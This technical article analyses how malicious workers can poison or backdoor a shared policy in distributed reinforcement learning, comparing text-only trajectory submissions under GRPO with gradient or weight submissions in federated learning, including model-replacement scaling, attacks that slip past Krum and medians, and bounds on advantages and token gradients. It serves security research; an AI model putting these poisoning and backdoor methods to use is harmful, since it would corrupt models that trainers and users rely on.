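# What a malicious worker can do to a shared policy by submitting trajectories rather than gradients

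## What workers send and who computes the update

Distributed reinforcement learning trains an AI model on many machines at once, some of which may belong to strangers. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a large language model, generating the attempts takes most of the computing, since the model may write thousands of answers for each round of updates. Several networks therefore have outside machines, called workers, generate the attempts, while a trusted machine, called the trainer, updates the weights. Workers send back trajectories, also called rollouts. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, which for a language model means a prompt and its completion.

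In federated learning, an older arrangement, workers compute updates themselves. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for phones. Each phone trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back only a gradient (a direction and amount of change for every weight) or a full set of weights. An attacker who controls a phone can submit any numbers. A malicious worker who may send only trajectories has to act through text, from which the trainer computes the update. How much this limits an attacker depends on which numbers the trainer computes and which it accepts from outside, and this varies even among similar systems.

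### From a completion to a change in the weights

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with weights $\theta$, viewed as a function that gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability based on the text so far. In one training step, a worker samples several completions to a prompt from the policy. A reward function scores them, often with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, uses them to compute a loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

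The core of the calculation is one expression, the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes it for general states and actions. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ it becomes:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes token $y_t$ more likely after the text before it. The advantage $A$ is a single number that measures how well the attempt went compared with some standard. The update raises the token's probability if $A$ is positive and lowers it if $A$ is negative, and the magnitude of $A$ determines how strongly. The trainer sums these terms over all tokens in a completion, because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it.

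The derivation of this formula assumes that the trajectories were sampled from the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ over trajectories $\tau$ that the policy produces, so changing $\theta$ also changes which trajectories are likely. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the gradient of $J$ into another expectation, $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)]$, where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the whole trajectory. The trainer can estimate this expectation by averaging over samples from $\pi_\theta$, but nothing in the computation ensures that the samples came from there. A trainer can evaluate $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ for any string, including one the policy would almost never produce. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) uses this deliberately in SAPO,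 a training method from the company Gensyn, in which a machine that receives another machine's completion treats it as though its own policy had produced it, "regardless of how unlikely".

Many trainers of language models get their advantages from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO needs no second model to predict how well an attempt should go. It compares $G$ completions to the same prompt with one another, using their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

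$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model writes four completions to an arithmetic problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the correct completion an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the second completion were also right, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would be +1, +1, −1, −1. The first completion would then have little more than half its former weight in the policy update, even though its text is unchanged. If all four were right, every reward would equal the mean, so the numerator of each advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing.

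Every token in completion $i$ receives the same $\hat A_i$, whether or not that token had anything to do with the answer. Leaving aside differences in how implementations average over length, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat A_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$ with a small step size $\eta$. (The full GRPO objective also includes ratio clipping, which ignores further gain from a token once its probability has moved by a set factor since the start of the step.)

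Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline, such as a mean, that does not depend on the action adds zero to the gradient on average and reduces noise. This holds when the tokens are sampled from the policy being trained. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) shows that when they come from another distribution $q$, even a constant advantage leaves a term equivalent to supervised training toward $q$, so the policy drifts toward $q$. The paper is about honest workers whose hardware or numerical precision differs from the trainer's, but the same algebra applies to a worker who deliberately submits different tokens.

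### Federated averaging in the same notation

Let worker $k$ hold $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples, and let $F_k(\theta)$ be the average loss on them. In the simplest scheme that McMahan and colleagues describe, each worker sends its gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(\theta_t)$ and the server computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Equivalently, each worker takes the step itself, $\theta^k_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta g_k$, and the server averages the resulting weights, $\theta_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta^k_{t+1}$. In federated averaging, each worker takes many such steps on its own data before sending its weights, which saves rounds of communication. Because the data never leave the phone, the server cannot count $n_k$ itself either.

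A server that averages submissions can treat any set of weights as a gradient and vice versa, so an attacker gains little from being allowed to send one rather than the other. With either, a worker can carry out model replacement by scaling its submission so that averaging produces the worker's own model.

Reinforcement learning also follows this pattern. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) contrasts "parallel" reinforcement learning, where workers send trajectories to a central server, with federated reinforcement learning, where each worker runs its own trajectories, computes a policy gradient from them and sends only the gradient. Both can use the same policy gradient formula, evaluated on different machines. But a server that receives only the gradient $g_k$ cannot tell whether it was computed from any trajectory.

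### One scheme for both systems

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, describe all such systems with three operations. Each worker produces a message, an aggregation rule combines what the messages contribute, and an update rule moves the weights. Write $m_i$ for worker $i$'s message and $v_i$ for the vector that enters the aggregation:

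$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}\big(\theta_t,\ \mathrm{Agg}(v_1,\dots,v_n)\big)$$

In federated learning, the worker sends the vector itself, so $v_i = m_i$. In a trajectory-only system, $m_i$ is a string, and the trainer computes $v_i = \hat A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$ from it. Both systems may aggregate the vectors with a plain average and use the same optimiser for the update, so they need to differ only in what a message may contain.

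Real systems differ in how much they have workers send. Reliquary, the open network on which Fanucci and El Hassani ran their method, is among the most restrictive. A worker receives a prompt and returns only tokens, without a reward or probabilities.

Other designs let the worker choose the prompt as well. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) distinguishes "horizontal" training, where all workers answer the same prompts, from "vertical" training, where each worker picks its own prompt and writes the entire group of completions, and so controls the comparison as well as the text. SAPO has no central trainer. Each machine trains its own policy on a mix of its own and other machines' completions, so every honest recipient acts as a trainer. Workers have even more control in SAPO because they broadcast the question together with its reference answer and the instructions for checking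 it. The recipient computes the reward itself, but using the sender's answer key. Unless the recipient can look the question up elsewhere, this is closer to letting workers report their own reward than to letting them pick a prompt.

In some systems, workers report their own rewards. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on trajectories from volunteers' machines, and accepted rewards and advantages from those machines as long as the values fell within set bounds. It controlled other quantities more strictly, fixing the prompts by a random seed and computing token probabilities on the trainer's side.

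The least obvious item workers send is the reported token probabilities. A worker's copy of the policy is often a few steps old or runs at a different precision, and standard corrections for this use $q$, the probability that the worker's copy gave each token. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes such a system, which logs these probabilities at generation time and passes them to the trainer. This is normal when one organisation owns both the workers and the trainer, but Fanucci and El Hassani point out that it is a weakness when the workers are strangers, because the reported $q$ sets the weight of the worker's own tokens. The basic correction multiplies a token's term by $\pi_\theta / q$, so a worker who reports a tenth of the true $q$ makes the token count ten times as much, up to any cap on the ratio.

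The table orders these designs from strict to permissive. The first four rows accumulate, although an actual system may skip one.

| The worker supplies | The trainer still computes | What the worker sets directly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | Reward, advantage, token probabilities, gradient, update | The text $y$ | Reliquary (Fanucci and El Hassani) |
| Also the choice of prompt | The same, given a trustworthy answer key | $x$ and $y$, often for a whole group | Vertical training (Blagoev and colleagues) |
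| Also rewards or advantages | Token probabilities, gradient, update | The sign and size of $\hat A$ | INTELLECT-2, within bounds and with fixed prompts |
| Also token probabilities | Gradient, update | A separate multiplier on each token | Corrections that rely on a reported $q$ |
| A gradient | Average, update | All of $v$ | Federated reinforcement learning (Fang and colleagues) |
| A full set of weights | Average | All of $v$, over many local steps | Federated averaging (McMahan and colleagues) |

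### Why designers chose text

The published case for sending trajectories is mostly about bandwidth and idle hardware. Each INTELLECT-2 step used 4,096 completions of at most about 32,000 tokens, so at four bytes a token, the text from all workers together would total at most roughly half a gigabyte per step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model at 128 gigabytes, and in a gradient-sharing system every participant has to send one. Their compression method, for trainers that exchange the net result of several local steps, cuts the payload for a 7-billion-parameter model from 30.5 gigabytes to 1.77. That is still a large upload for a home connection, and a worker sending trajectories could upload a few megabytes of text instead.

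Generation is also easy to divide among workers because completions don't depend on each other. Workers don't need to communicate with one another, and a slow machine just contributes less. Generation also takes enough computation to be worth distributing. INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computation on generation as on training, and Fanucci and El Hassani cite a recent run that used 4,096 of its 4,864 chips for generation. Workers can even use a slightly outdated policy. In tests on a smaller model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training on completions from a policy up to four steps old worked about as well as training on fresh ones.

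Workers still have to receive the policy's weights. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes 16 gigabytes per worker per step for an 8-billion-parameter model, or about two minutes on a one-gigabit link. Around 1% of the stored values change in a typical step, so the system sends only the changes, which shrinks the transfer 79-fold. The transfer matters for security because a worker needs a recent copy of the weights to sample from the current policy, so the network has to give them to anyone it lets in.

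None of this applies to small models with private data. McMahan and colleagues wanted to keep data on the phone because it was sensitive or large compared with the model. Fang and colleagues reject sending trajectories for medical records and household devices for similar reasons. In language-model training, by contrast, the model is far larger than the text, and the prompts often come from a public dataset.

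### The attacker

Three things describe an attacker: how much of the training it controls, what it knows, and what it is after.

Bouaziz and colleagues measure control as a ratio $\alpha$, the fraction of messages in a step that come from the attacker. With GRPO, this ratio doesn't fully describe the attacker's control, because each completion's advantage depends on the others in its group. In the main experiments of Blagoev and colleagues, each step has 32 prompts with 12 completions each, and one machine in four is dishonest. In horizontal training, it writes 3 of the 12 completions for every prompt. In vertical training, it writes all 12 for 8 of the prompts. The attacker writes 96 of the 384 completions in both cases, but it controls the whole comparison group only in vertical training.

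Bouaziz and colleagues assume an attacker that sees the current weights, the aggregation rule and the update rule, but has to estimate the honest workers' messages for the current step from similar data. Fang and colleagues call an attacker full-knowledge if it sees every worker's update, and partial-knowledge if it sees only the updates of the machines it controls. The natural assumption for a worker in a trajectory network is that it knows the weights but does not see the honest workers' messages. Such a worker often has the reward function too. Blagoev and colleagues assume that it does, and that it can find worked solutions to the prompts.

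A malicious worker may attempt an availability attack, which tries to make the model useless in general and so has to overpower the honest contributions on the whole task. A targeted attack plants one behaviour and leaves general performance intact, so it doesn't have to counter most of those contributions. In a trajectory system it can even earn high rewards, since a completion may contain both a right answer and the behaviour the attacker wants to spread. In training from human preferences, attackers have usually corrupted the preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) observes that GRPO with rule-based rewards has no such labels, and names completions from untrusted machines as a remaining route for attack.

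Whatever its goal, the attacker can act only through $v$, the vector that its message contributes to the average. A worker who submits gradients controls the size of $v$ relative to the honest contributions. It also controls the direction of $v$, which can be any direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. Finally, it controls the timing, because it sees $\theta_t$ before it answers and can compute a new $v$ at every step. For each row of the table, the question is which of these three the worker still controls, and how tightly that control is limited.

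Of the differences between gradient and trajectory attackers, timing is the easiest to get wrong. Bouaziz and colleagues point out that researchers have usually let gradient attackers act at every step, while requiring data poisoners, who supply chosen training data without tampering with the computation, to prepare all their data in advance. Such a comparison confuses the effect of what attackers send with the effect of how often they can send it. In a live network, a trajectory-only worker receives new weights every few minutes and can tailor each completion to them, much as a gradient attacker would. So most of the control it loses relative to a gradient attacker must be over the size and direction of the update.

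## Theory: what one worker can do by sending gradients or weights

A server that averages its workers' gradients gives any one of them complete control over the result, provided that worker knows what the others sent. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in one line. They call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction. Suppose worker $n$ is Byzantine and wants the average of all $n$ gradients to equal some vector $U$. Setting $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i = U$ and solving for the worker's own term gives

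$$v_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} v_i$$

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter. The four honest workers send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the attacker wants an average of −1, so that the model moves the wrong way. It sends 5 × (−1) − 4 = −9, which makes the average (4 − 9)/5 = −1. Unequal weights in the average don't help the server, because an attacker whose vector has weight $\lambda_n$ can divide by $\lambda_n$ instead of multiplying by $n$. Only a weight of zero would stop the attacker, and to assign it the server would have to know which worker is the attacker.

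The formula requires the attacker to control the direction, size and timing of its gradient, because $U$ can point anywhere, the factor $n$ undoes the averaging, and the subtracted sum changes every round. In practice the attacker has to estimate that sum. In the example, an attacker who guesses that each honest gradient is about 1 still sends −9. If the attacker ignores the honest workers and sends −5, the average is −0.2, which is smaller in magnitude than intended but still has the wrong sign.

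### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, turned this into an attack that doesn't require seeing anyone else's submission. In their version of federated averaging, the server picks $m$ of the $n$ workers each round. Each sends the change from its local training, $v_i = \theta^i_{t+1} - \theta_t$, and the server computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i$$

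where $\eta$ is now a learning rate that the server applies to the combined update. The attacker has trained its own model $X$, which performs the normal task well but also contains a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. It wants $\theta_{t+1} = X$. Solving for its own submission gives

$$v_m = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - \theta_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} v_i \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\eta}(X - \theta_t)$$

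The attacker takes the difference between its model $X$ and the current one, multiplies it by $n/\eta$, and leaves out the sum of the honest workers' updates, which it can't see. Leaving out the sum makes little difference, because the new model is $X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i<m} v_i$, which is the attacker's model plus the step the honest workers would have taken anyway.

Close to convergence, that honest step nearly vanishes. Each honest update can still be large, because each worker's data pull the weights toward patterns specific to that worker. But at a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the workers' losses sum to zero, so the updates mostly cancel. Early in training, the updates don't cancel because all the workers are still learning the same common patterns, and the large shared update soon overwrites the backdoor. Even late in training, the cancellation is only approximate.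 Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that honest deviations did not cancel in their experiments, and used a factor between 1 and the number of workers.

One round can be enough because the attacker can take as many training steps as it likes on its own machine beforehand, then have the server apply the entire resulting change at once. An honest worker contributes only a small part of one step. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw backdoor accuracy reach almost 100% right after a single submission. It then declined as honest training continued, though a federated model that keeps learning after deployment gives the attacker more chances to be picked.

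### One worker among a hundred

The image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues used $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, so the factor $n/\eta$ was 100. Their word-prediction task had about 80,000 workers and $\eta = 800$, which again gives a factor of about 100. Ten workers took part in each round of the image experiments, so if the server had averaged their updates, the factor would have been 10.

Suppose an honest update has length 1 and $X$ is also at distance 1 from the current model. Replacing the model with $X$ then takes a submission of length 100. If the server limits submissions to length 1, the worker's submission moves the model by 0.01, or 1% of the way to $X$. If $X$ is five times as far away, full replacement takes a submission of length 500, and one limited to length 1 moves the model 0.2% of the way.

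A worker limited to updates of honest length could try to move the model further by repeating the same update every round. Without opposition, it would move the model a distance of 1 in 100 rounds. How strongly the honest workers oppose it depends on the direction. Suppose all 100 workers take part in every round, and each honest update reverses a fraction $k$ of the model's displacement $d$ along the attacker's direction. The honest updates cancel the attacker's when $99kd = 1$. With $k = 0.1$, the model stalls at a displacement of about 0.1, however long the attacker persists. With $k = 0.001$, the updates cancel at a displacement of about 10, and the model passes a displacement of 1 after roughly 105 rounds.

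The second case resembles a backdoor with a rare trigger, since honest data contain almost nothing about the trigger. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the weights encode individual words, and honest workers adjust only the entries for words in their own data. A limit on length therefore protects much better against an availability attack than against a targeted one.

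### Limiting size

Norm bounding imposes such a limit. The server chooses a maximum length $M$ and shrinks anything longer:

$$v_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{v_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert v_i\rVert / M)}$$

Under the averaging rule above, no worker can then move the model by more than $\eta M/n$ in a round. Multiplying a submission by 100 has no effect if it was already at the limit. But the formula doesn't change the submission's direction, and an attacker can train its model so that the final submission fits within $M$.

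Sun, Kairouz and colleagues' *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) gave the attacker this advantage by assuming that it knew $M$. Thirty workers took part in each round, and in most rounds 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 suppressed the backdoor with almost no loss on the main task, but a limit of 5 did not suppress it. The paper left open whether an attacker could do better by constructing the worst allowed vector directly or by planning across several rounds. A bound gave less protection in Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro's *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), where it cut backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26% on one image task but left it at 60% or more on word prediction.

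Choosing $M$ is hard because honest updates vary in length. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) considers the median length of the submissions as a bound, but notes that a malicious update shrunk to the median is still longer than many honest ones. Its defence therefore also uses the length of the shortest submission as a stricter bound. But tight bounds can discard some of what honest workers have learned. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rejected a median-based bound because it greatly reduced accuracy. Many federated systems also encrypt submissions so that the server sees only their sum. To enforce a bound in these systems, the server needs each worker to prove cryptographically that its update is short enough.

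### Limiting direction

Other defences replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the workers' proposed changes for each weight. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest few values for each weight and averages the rest. In the five-worker example, where the attacker sent −9, the median is 1.0 and the mean after trimming one value from each end is about 0.93.

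Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole vectors. To guard against $f$ attackers among $n$ workers, it scores each submission by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then adopts the submission with the lowest score. It counts only near neighbours because, if the score included every distance, one attacker could send a huge vector to move the centre of the submissions far away, and a second could get its own submission chosen by placing it at the new centre. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring submissions.

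These rules keep the result close to the honest submissions, but it can still move the model in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is one of the honest gradients but has the opposite sign to the honest mean of 0.1.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built a general attack that exploits this weakness. For each weight, let $\mu$ be the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the honest values. The malicious workers all submit $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that some honest values are further from the mean. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest submissions, because it can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from what its own machines would have sent if they were honest.

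In Baruch and colleagues' example, the attacker controls 24 of 50 workers and needs two honest workers with values beyond its own to make its value the median. They set the shift at $z = 1.75$ standard deviations because 4% of a normal distribution, or two workers in 50, lies above that point. But the two must come from the 26 honest workers, and two in 26 gives a limit closer to 1.43. The attack doesn't depend on the exact figure, since even a shift of one standard deviation sometimes gave the attacker control of training.

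Krum fails because a malicious submission can be closer to the honest submissions than they are to one another. Suppose honest errors are independent across $d$ weights, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average squared distance between two honest submissions is then $2d\sigma^2$, while a malicious submission shifted by $z\sigma$ in every weight lies at $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$ from an honest one. The second distance is smaller for any $z$ below 1, so Krum tends to select the malicious submission. Krum also adopts one submission whole, so the attacker no longer needs to scale it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that this makes replacement easier, because a backdoored model close to the current one can be selected without modification.

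The shift can still be large in the direction the attacker chooses. With a million weights, moving each by $\sigma$ gives a total length of 1,000$\sigma$, the same as a typical honest error. But an honest error is spread over a million directions, with only about $\sigma$ along any one of them, whereas the attacker puts the full 1,000$\sigma$ along a single direction. A server operator who knew this direction could spot the attack immediately. Some robust methods for high-dimensional data do better than the median, but *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) notes that the computation they need grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes them impractical for large models.

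Krum's guarantee is proven only under a demanding condition. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, protection against one attacker among 100 workers requires the true gradient to be more than 14 times as long as the typical error in a single honest worker's estimate. For ten attackers, the figure is about 21. As training converges, the true gradient shrinks toward zero but the errors remain, so the guarantee stops applying at about the point where model replacement works best.

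Differences in the workers' data make the problem even harder, because a server that receives an unusual update can't tell whether it came from an attacker or from an honest worker with unusual data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that every algorithm therefore leaves some error in the worst case, proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share of workers and $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest gradients differ. The paper's "mimic" attack copies one honest worker's submissions, so that this worker's data count several times over, and no filter can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows that such differences also lower the share of attackers that any method can tolerate, from one half to $1/(2+B^2)$, where $B$ describes how fast the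 differences grow with the gradient. At $B = 1$ the limit is one third.

When a single model can fit everyone's data, all honest gradients shrink to zero together, so a malicious gradient stands out late in training. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the true optimum in this case if the differences between workers are mild enough. When no single model fits everyone's data, robust rules may do more harm than good. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that median aggregation cut the accuracy of their word-prediction model from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

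### Limiting the fresh choice each round

A shift too small to distinguish from one round's noise can still add up, because honest errors change direction from round to round while the attacker keeps pushing the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this defeats any rule that treats each round separately, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Some error remains however long training runs, in proportion to the malicious share of workers and the variance of honest gradients.

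Their remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum. If each new gradient counts for 10% of the average and successive errors are independent, the standard deviation of honest submissions falls to about 23% of its former value. Averaging doesn't shrink a persistent bias, so to stay hidden the attacker must use a bias less than a quarter as large as before. The defence relies on workers keeping the same identity. If the attacker can return under a new name each round, the server has no history to use, and the impossibility result applies to every algorithm.

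Attackers can also use information from earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues paired momentum with centered clipping, which limits how far each submission can be from a reference point such as the previous round's result. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura and Özfatura, 2022) introduces an attack that gets around this rule and others, and that reduced test accuracy by up to 33% on image tasks.

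### Replacement against current rules

Researchers still treat replacement as a standard threat. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) tests its defence against submissions scaled by $n/\eta$, and *CARVY-FL* (2026) takes a backdoor combined with replacement as its main threat. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls the attack less realistic, arguing that it usually requires privileged access and precise control over aggregation to avoid detection. The objection about precision is weak when the server only averages submissions, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues got high backdoor accuracy with scaling factors well below $n/\eta$, and factors above it didn't break the model. The objection is stronger when the server inspects submissions.

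*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared both situations in one benchmark, with 10% of workers malicious. The table gives the share of images carrying the attacker's fixed trigger that an image classifier put in the attacker's chosen class.

| Aggregation rule | One round, scaled for replacement | Many rounds, unscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Norm bounding | 0.0% | 48.9% |
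| Coordinate-wise median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

Norm bounding stopped replacement completely but barely weakened the patient attack, as expected of a rule that restricts only size. Krum worked well against the patient attack but failed against replacement. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled submissions were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum selected them as the consensus. The round probably contained more attackers than Krum was set to tolerate. Otherwise, distant honest submissions would have counted towards every malicious submission's score and made it very poor. Krum's good result against unscaled attacks didn't extend to triggers that the attacker had optimised against the model, one of which succeeded 100% of the time.

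Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, matched Krum's setting to the number of attackers, which was three of the ten workers in each round. Simple scaling succeeded 98.5% of the time against plain averaging, but only 7.9% against Krum and 5.4% against Multi-Krum. Their own attack succeeded 100% of the time against Krum and 99.7% against Multi-Krum. The attacker first trains several clean models to learn what honest updates look like. It then trains a model with the backdoor and adjusts the resulting update until it lies among the clean ones and has a normal length. The attacker never sees an honest worker's submission, but it must be able to set every weight in its own.

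## Theory: how far a trajectory can move the policy when the trainer computes the loss

A worker who sends only text can't set any entry of its update vector directly. The trainer builds the vector from the text by multiplying a few factors together, and most of these factors have a maximum. Under GRPO, completion $i$ contributes

$$v_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \hat A_i\; m_{i,t}\;\rho_{i,t}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

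As before, $\hat A_i$ is the advantage and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability at the start of the step. A step is one batch of trajectories and every update the trainer makes from it. The switch $m_{i,t}$ is 0 if ratio clipping removes the token and 1 otherwise. A worker who submits text can increase its effect on the policy only by looking for text that makes these factors large, whereas a worker who submits gradients can multiply its gradient by 100.

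### The advantage

Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, the $G$ advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to $G$. Suppose one completion has advantage $a$. The other $G-1$ must then sum to $-a$, and their squares add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$, the value when they are all equal. So $a^2 + a^2/(G-1) \le G$, which gives

$$|a| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

For a group of 16, the advantage is capped at 3.87 in magnitude. A completion gets 3.87 if it is the only success in its group and −3.87 if it is the only failure. If the other 15 completions get a reward of 0, a reward of a million produces the same advantage as a reward of 1.

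The figure assumes the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it. Dividing by $G-1$ lowers the cap slightly, to 3.75. Many trainers also add a small constant to the denominator, which lowers the cap a little more. *OR Else* (2026) includes this constant to prevent division by a standard deviation near zero.

An attacker usually cares more about the combined weight of several completions. If a share $p$ of the group earns reward 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Multiplying by their share of the group gives the successes' combined weight:

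$$p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

In a group of 16, a single success has an advantage of 3.87 but a combined weight of only 0.24. Four successes have advantages of 1.73 each and a combined weight of 0.43, and eight have advantages of 1 each and the maximum combined weight of 0.5. Blagoev and colleagues plot this curve for poisoned completions and note that the effect is already fairly strong when these make up a fifth of the group. The formula gives 0.4 at that share. The failures have the same combined weight with the opposite sign, so the absolute advantages in a group never average more than 1.

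A worker who writes a whole group can set $p$ by including completions that fail. When honest workers write part of the group, $p$ also depends on their success rate. Suppose an attacker writes 3 of 12 completions and all three earn full reward. The malicious completions have a combined weight of 0.43 if every honest completion fails, 0.23 if 40% of the honest ones succeed, and 0.07 if 90% do. This attack therefore weakens as the model learns the task.

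Dividing by the standard deviation caps the effect of large rewards but also magnifies tiny differences. INTELLECT-2 asked for answers of a given length and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token a completion was over or under the target. Suppose all 16 completions are correct, but 15 miss the target by 100 tokens and one hits it exactly. The 15 each get a reward of 0.97 and the other gets 1.00, but its advantage is 3.87, the same as if it alone had solved the problem.

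Lambert describes this bias toward groups with little variation and a proposal to drop the division. Without the division, the same completion would have an advantage of only 0.03. But the cap would then depend on the range of possible rewards. A completion that overran its target by 30,000 tokens in a group otherwise on target would have an advantage of about −8.4.

### The gradient of one token

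The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) derives the gradient with respect to these scores. Apart from the weight, it is $e_y - \pi$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of token $y$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\pi$ lists all the probabilities. Its squared length is

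$$(1-\pi_y)^2 + \sum_{j\ne y}\pi_j^2 \;\le\; 2(1-\pi_y)^2$$

because the other probabilities sum to $1-\pi_y$. The length is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,(1-\pi_y)$, and never more than $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

The length is at most 0.014 for a token that the policy gives a probability of 99%, 0.71 for a token at 50%, and 1.41 for a one-in-a-million token. An unexpected token can thus have about 100 times the effect of an expected one. Choosing a token with a probability below 1% raises the limit very little, since it is already 1.40 at 1%.

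However, the trainer changes weights, and a small gradient at the scores can become a large one in the weights. In the last layer, the weight gradient is $e_y - \pi$ multiplied by the hidden state, the vector that the rest of the network passes to that layer. The gradient's magnitude is the product of their magnitudes, and the hidden state's magnitude is not fixed. In earlier layers, the gradient also passes backwards through every later layer, and each may enlarge it. If 60 layers each enlarged it by 10%, it would grow about 300-fold.

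*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form. The signal at any layer's output is at most the token's weight times $\sqrt2\,(1-\pi_y)$ times the maximum stretch of each later layer. The stretches depend on the model's current weights, so the bound differs between models and can change during training. An attacker who has the weights could search for text with unusually large gradients, and the formula alone does not show how large they could get.

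For ordinary text, the simple rule works well. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues found that the size of the gradient over all the weights was roughly proportional to $1-\pi_y$. An update using only tokens with probabilities below 25% closely resembled the full update, and it shifted the probabilities of high-probability tokens more than an update using only those tokens did. A few unexpected tokens can therefore account for much of a batch's effect on the policy, including its effect on text that doesn't contain them.

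*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) had found the same pattern in classifiers, where poisoned images produced larger gradients than clean ones. The gap grew when the model had already learned the clean data, because the clean gradients were then smaller.

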